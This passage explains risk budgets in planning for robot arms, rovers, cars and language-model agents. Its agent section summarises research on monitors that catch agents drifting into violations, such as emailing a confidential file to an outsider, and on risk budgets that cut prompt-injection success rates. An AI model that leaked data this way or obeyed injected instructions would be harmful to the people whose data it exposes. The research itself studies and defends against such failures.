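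Real machines can operate under a risk limit for the whole task. In *Provably Safe Trajectory Generation for Manipulators Under Motion and Environmental Uncertainties* (2026), the user sets one risk tolerance for a robot arm, and the program divides it among an estimated maximum number of planning cycles. A real arm used the method to reach a target while moving around a person's arms. If the estimate is too high, the limit for each cycle is stricter than necessary, as with the limit of 0.5 in 10,000 at each junction.

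A planner can reduce the total risk without much more control effort. *Risk-Aware Kinodynamic Motion Planning Under Uncertainty For Safe Navigation on Planetary Environments* (2026) reports that refining an ordinary path reduced its joint collision risk by about 69%, and that accounting for risk from the start gave an initial path with about 97% less risk for a comparable control effort. These reductions are relative, so a path with 97% less risk may still exceed a cap on risk.

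Some researchers choose to measure risk one step at a time. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) replaces the average cost of each step with the average over its worst outcomes, for example the worst 5%. Any standard planner can then add up these costs, whereas methods that control the worst outcomes of the whole path need specially designed planners. However, the planner still minimises the total without setting an upper limit on it.

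### Recent tests on software agents

Software agents built on language models carry out tasks in many steps, such as reading files and sending emails, and steps that are harmless separately can be harmful together. In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) give the example of an agent that reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it to an outsider. They carried out 357 runs of 40 simulated office and programming tasks. After each step, they recorded the most sensitive data and the most powerful tool the agent had used so far, and whether its actions were reversible. From this they assigned one of five risk levels, the last of which is a violation.

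They then estimated the probability of moving from each level to another. An agent at the critical level had about a 7% chance of a violation at each step, so the formula for cumulative risk gives about a 30% chance within five steps. The five-step risk varied greatly by task. In communication tasks, it was 85% for an agent at the mild level, but in system administration and debugging it was below 5% from any level.

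The monitor raises an alarm when the predicted chance is too high. In 72 test runs, it detected 94.7% of violations and raised false alarms in 11.8% of safe runs. A language model that judged each step without any memory detected 52.6% and raised false alarms in 38.2%. Letting it see the last three actions raised detection only to 57.9% and increased false alarms to 47.1%.

Task type may explain most of the apparent benefit of tracking accumulated risk in these results. All 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs ended in violations, compared with 6 of the other 157. Flagging every communication and data-handling run, without looking at any step, would have caught 97% of the violations in the full dataset and wrongly flagged 12% of the safe runs. The labels also depend on which tools the agent used, not on what it sent, so a properly cleaned summary could count as a leak.

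Dhodapkar and Pishori also conclude that every agent left running indefinitely will eventually commit a violation, because in their model the chance of a violation never falls to zero. They point out that real agents finish their tasks and stop.

In *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026) give an agent one risk budget for a whole task. Before each step, the program samples several possible results, scores their danger and takes a weighted average of the worst ones. If that average is within the remaining budget, the agent proceeds and the program subtracts the step's actual risk from the budget. If not, the agent must try another step. After several failed attempts (three, for example), the program ends the task with a safe reply.

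In tests against prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the agent's input, the method reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 77% to 45%, averaged over four language models. For attacks hidden in material the agent retrieved, the rate fell from 49% to 30%. Removing the budget made the results much worse. With GPT-5.2, for example, the success rate of direct attacks rose from 48% to 81%.

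Pan and colleagues did not test separate limits for each step in place of the shared budget, so that comparison shows that some limit is needed, but not that the steps should share it. Their costs are danger scores from rules and a language model, so a budget of 20 does not correspond to any particular probability of harm.

*DreamGuard* (2026) separates actions that are immediately dangerous from those that become dangerous because of what came before. Its monitor can let an action pass, block it or hold it. It holds an action when the evidence is weak or the risk has built up gradually.

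### Waiting for information

A car can also put off a decision while it measures the truck again. Waiting is then another alternative, with its own risk, delay, and deadline after which the new measurement is useless.

Suppose that the risk of 1 in 10,000 for maintaining speed is an average. Nine times out of ten, the truck will be well clear and the risk is only 0.2 in 10,000. Otherwise, the truck is slower than it seems and the risk is 8.2 in 10,000. If the car keeps approaching while it takes another measurement, it can maintain its speed in the first case and stop in the second:

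| | Risk | Average delay | Penalty at 3 s per 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit now to maintaining speed | 1 in 10,000 | 3 s | 6 s |
| Measure first, then choose | 0.19 in 10,000 | 3.9 s | 4.5 s |

The measurement removes about four fifths of the risk and adds less than a second of delay on average. Slowing down to obtain it would be worth a delay of up to 1.5 seconds. A planner that scores only maintaining speed and stopping leaves out this option, whose advantage comes from a choice that the car makes later.

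The deadline is the last moment when the new information can change the action. At 30 km/h, with a one-second reaction time and braking at 6 m/s², the car needs about 14 metres to stop. If it is 30 metres from the line, it has a little under two seconds to measure. After that, learning that the truck is slow no longer helps, because the car cannot stop before the turn.

If the car stops at the line, it faces a new choice with every gap in the traffic. Suppose that waiting for a clear road takes another 12 seconds and adds a risk of 0.1 in 10,000. If the car is willing to wait 3 seconds to avoid a risk of 1 in 10,000, it should take any gap with a risk below 4.1 in 10,000. A cap on the risk of the whole trip might raise those 3 seconds to 10, and the car should then refuse any gap with a risk above 1.3 in 10,000. If the risk of being hit from behind builds up at a steady rate, two minutes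 at the line add as much risk as one turn at speed.

If the utility of delay is linear, the time already lost doesn't affect whether the car takes the next gap. With the concave curve from an earlier section, each further second lowers the utility by more, so after a long wait the car accepts a gap it would have refused on arrival. Human drivers may do the same, but a designer who doesn't want this behaviour in a car should keep the utility linear or limit the risk of each gap.

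Robots that use language models face a similar deadline because reasoning takes time. In *Staleness Deadlines for Motion Plans during Onboard Reasoning* (2026), a simulated robot keeps following its old plan while a language model interprets a sign or a delivery request. At a set time, the robot stops following that plan and brakes. The paper sets separate targets for close calls, wrong decisions and late arrivals, because longer reasoning may improve the robot's decision but also makes it follow an outdated plan for longer or arrive late.

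Gathering information can also be dangerous. *When Information is Worth the Risk* (2026) sets up an experiment in which a robot explores hazardous ground and a failure ends the trip, so the robot never observes the remaining places. The value of each later observation therefore has to be multiplied by the robot's probability of surviving until then. If every place on the path carries a 5% risk of failure, the robot has only a 60% chance of getting through the first ten, and a robot that leaves the most informative place until last will often not reach it.
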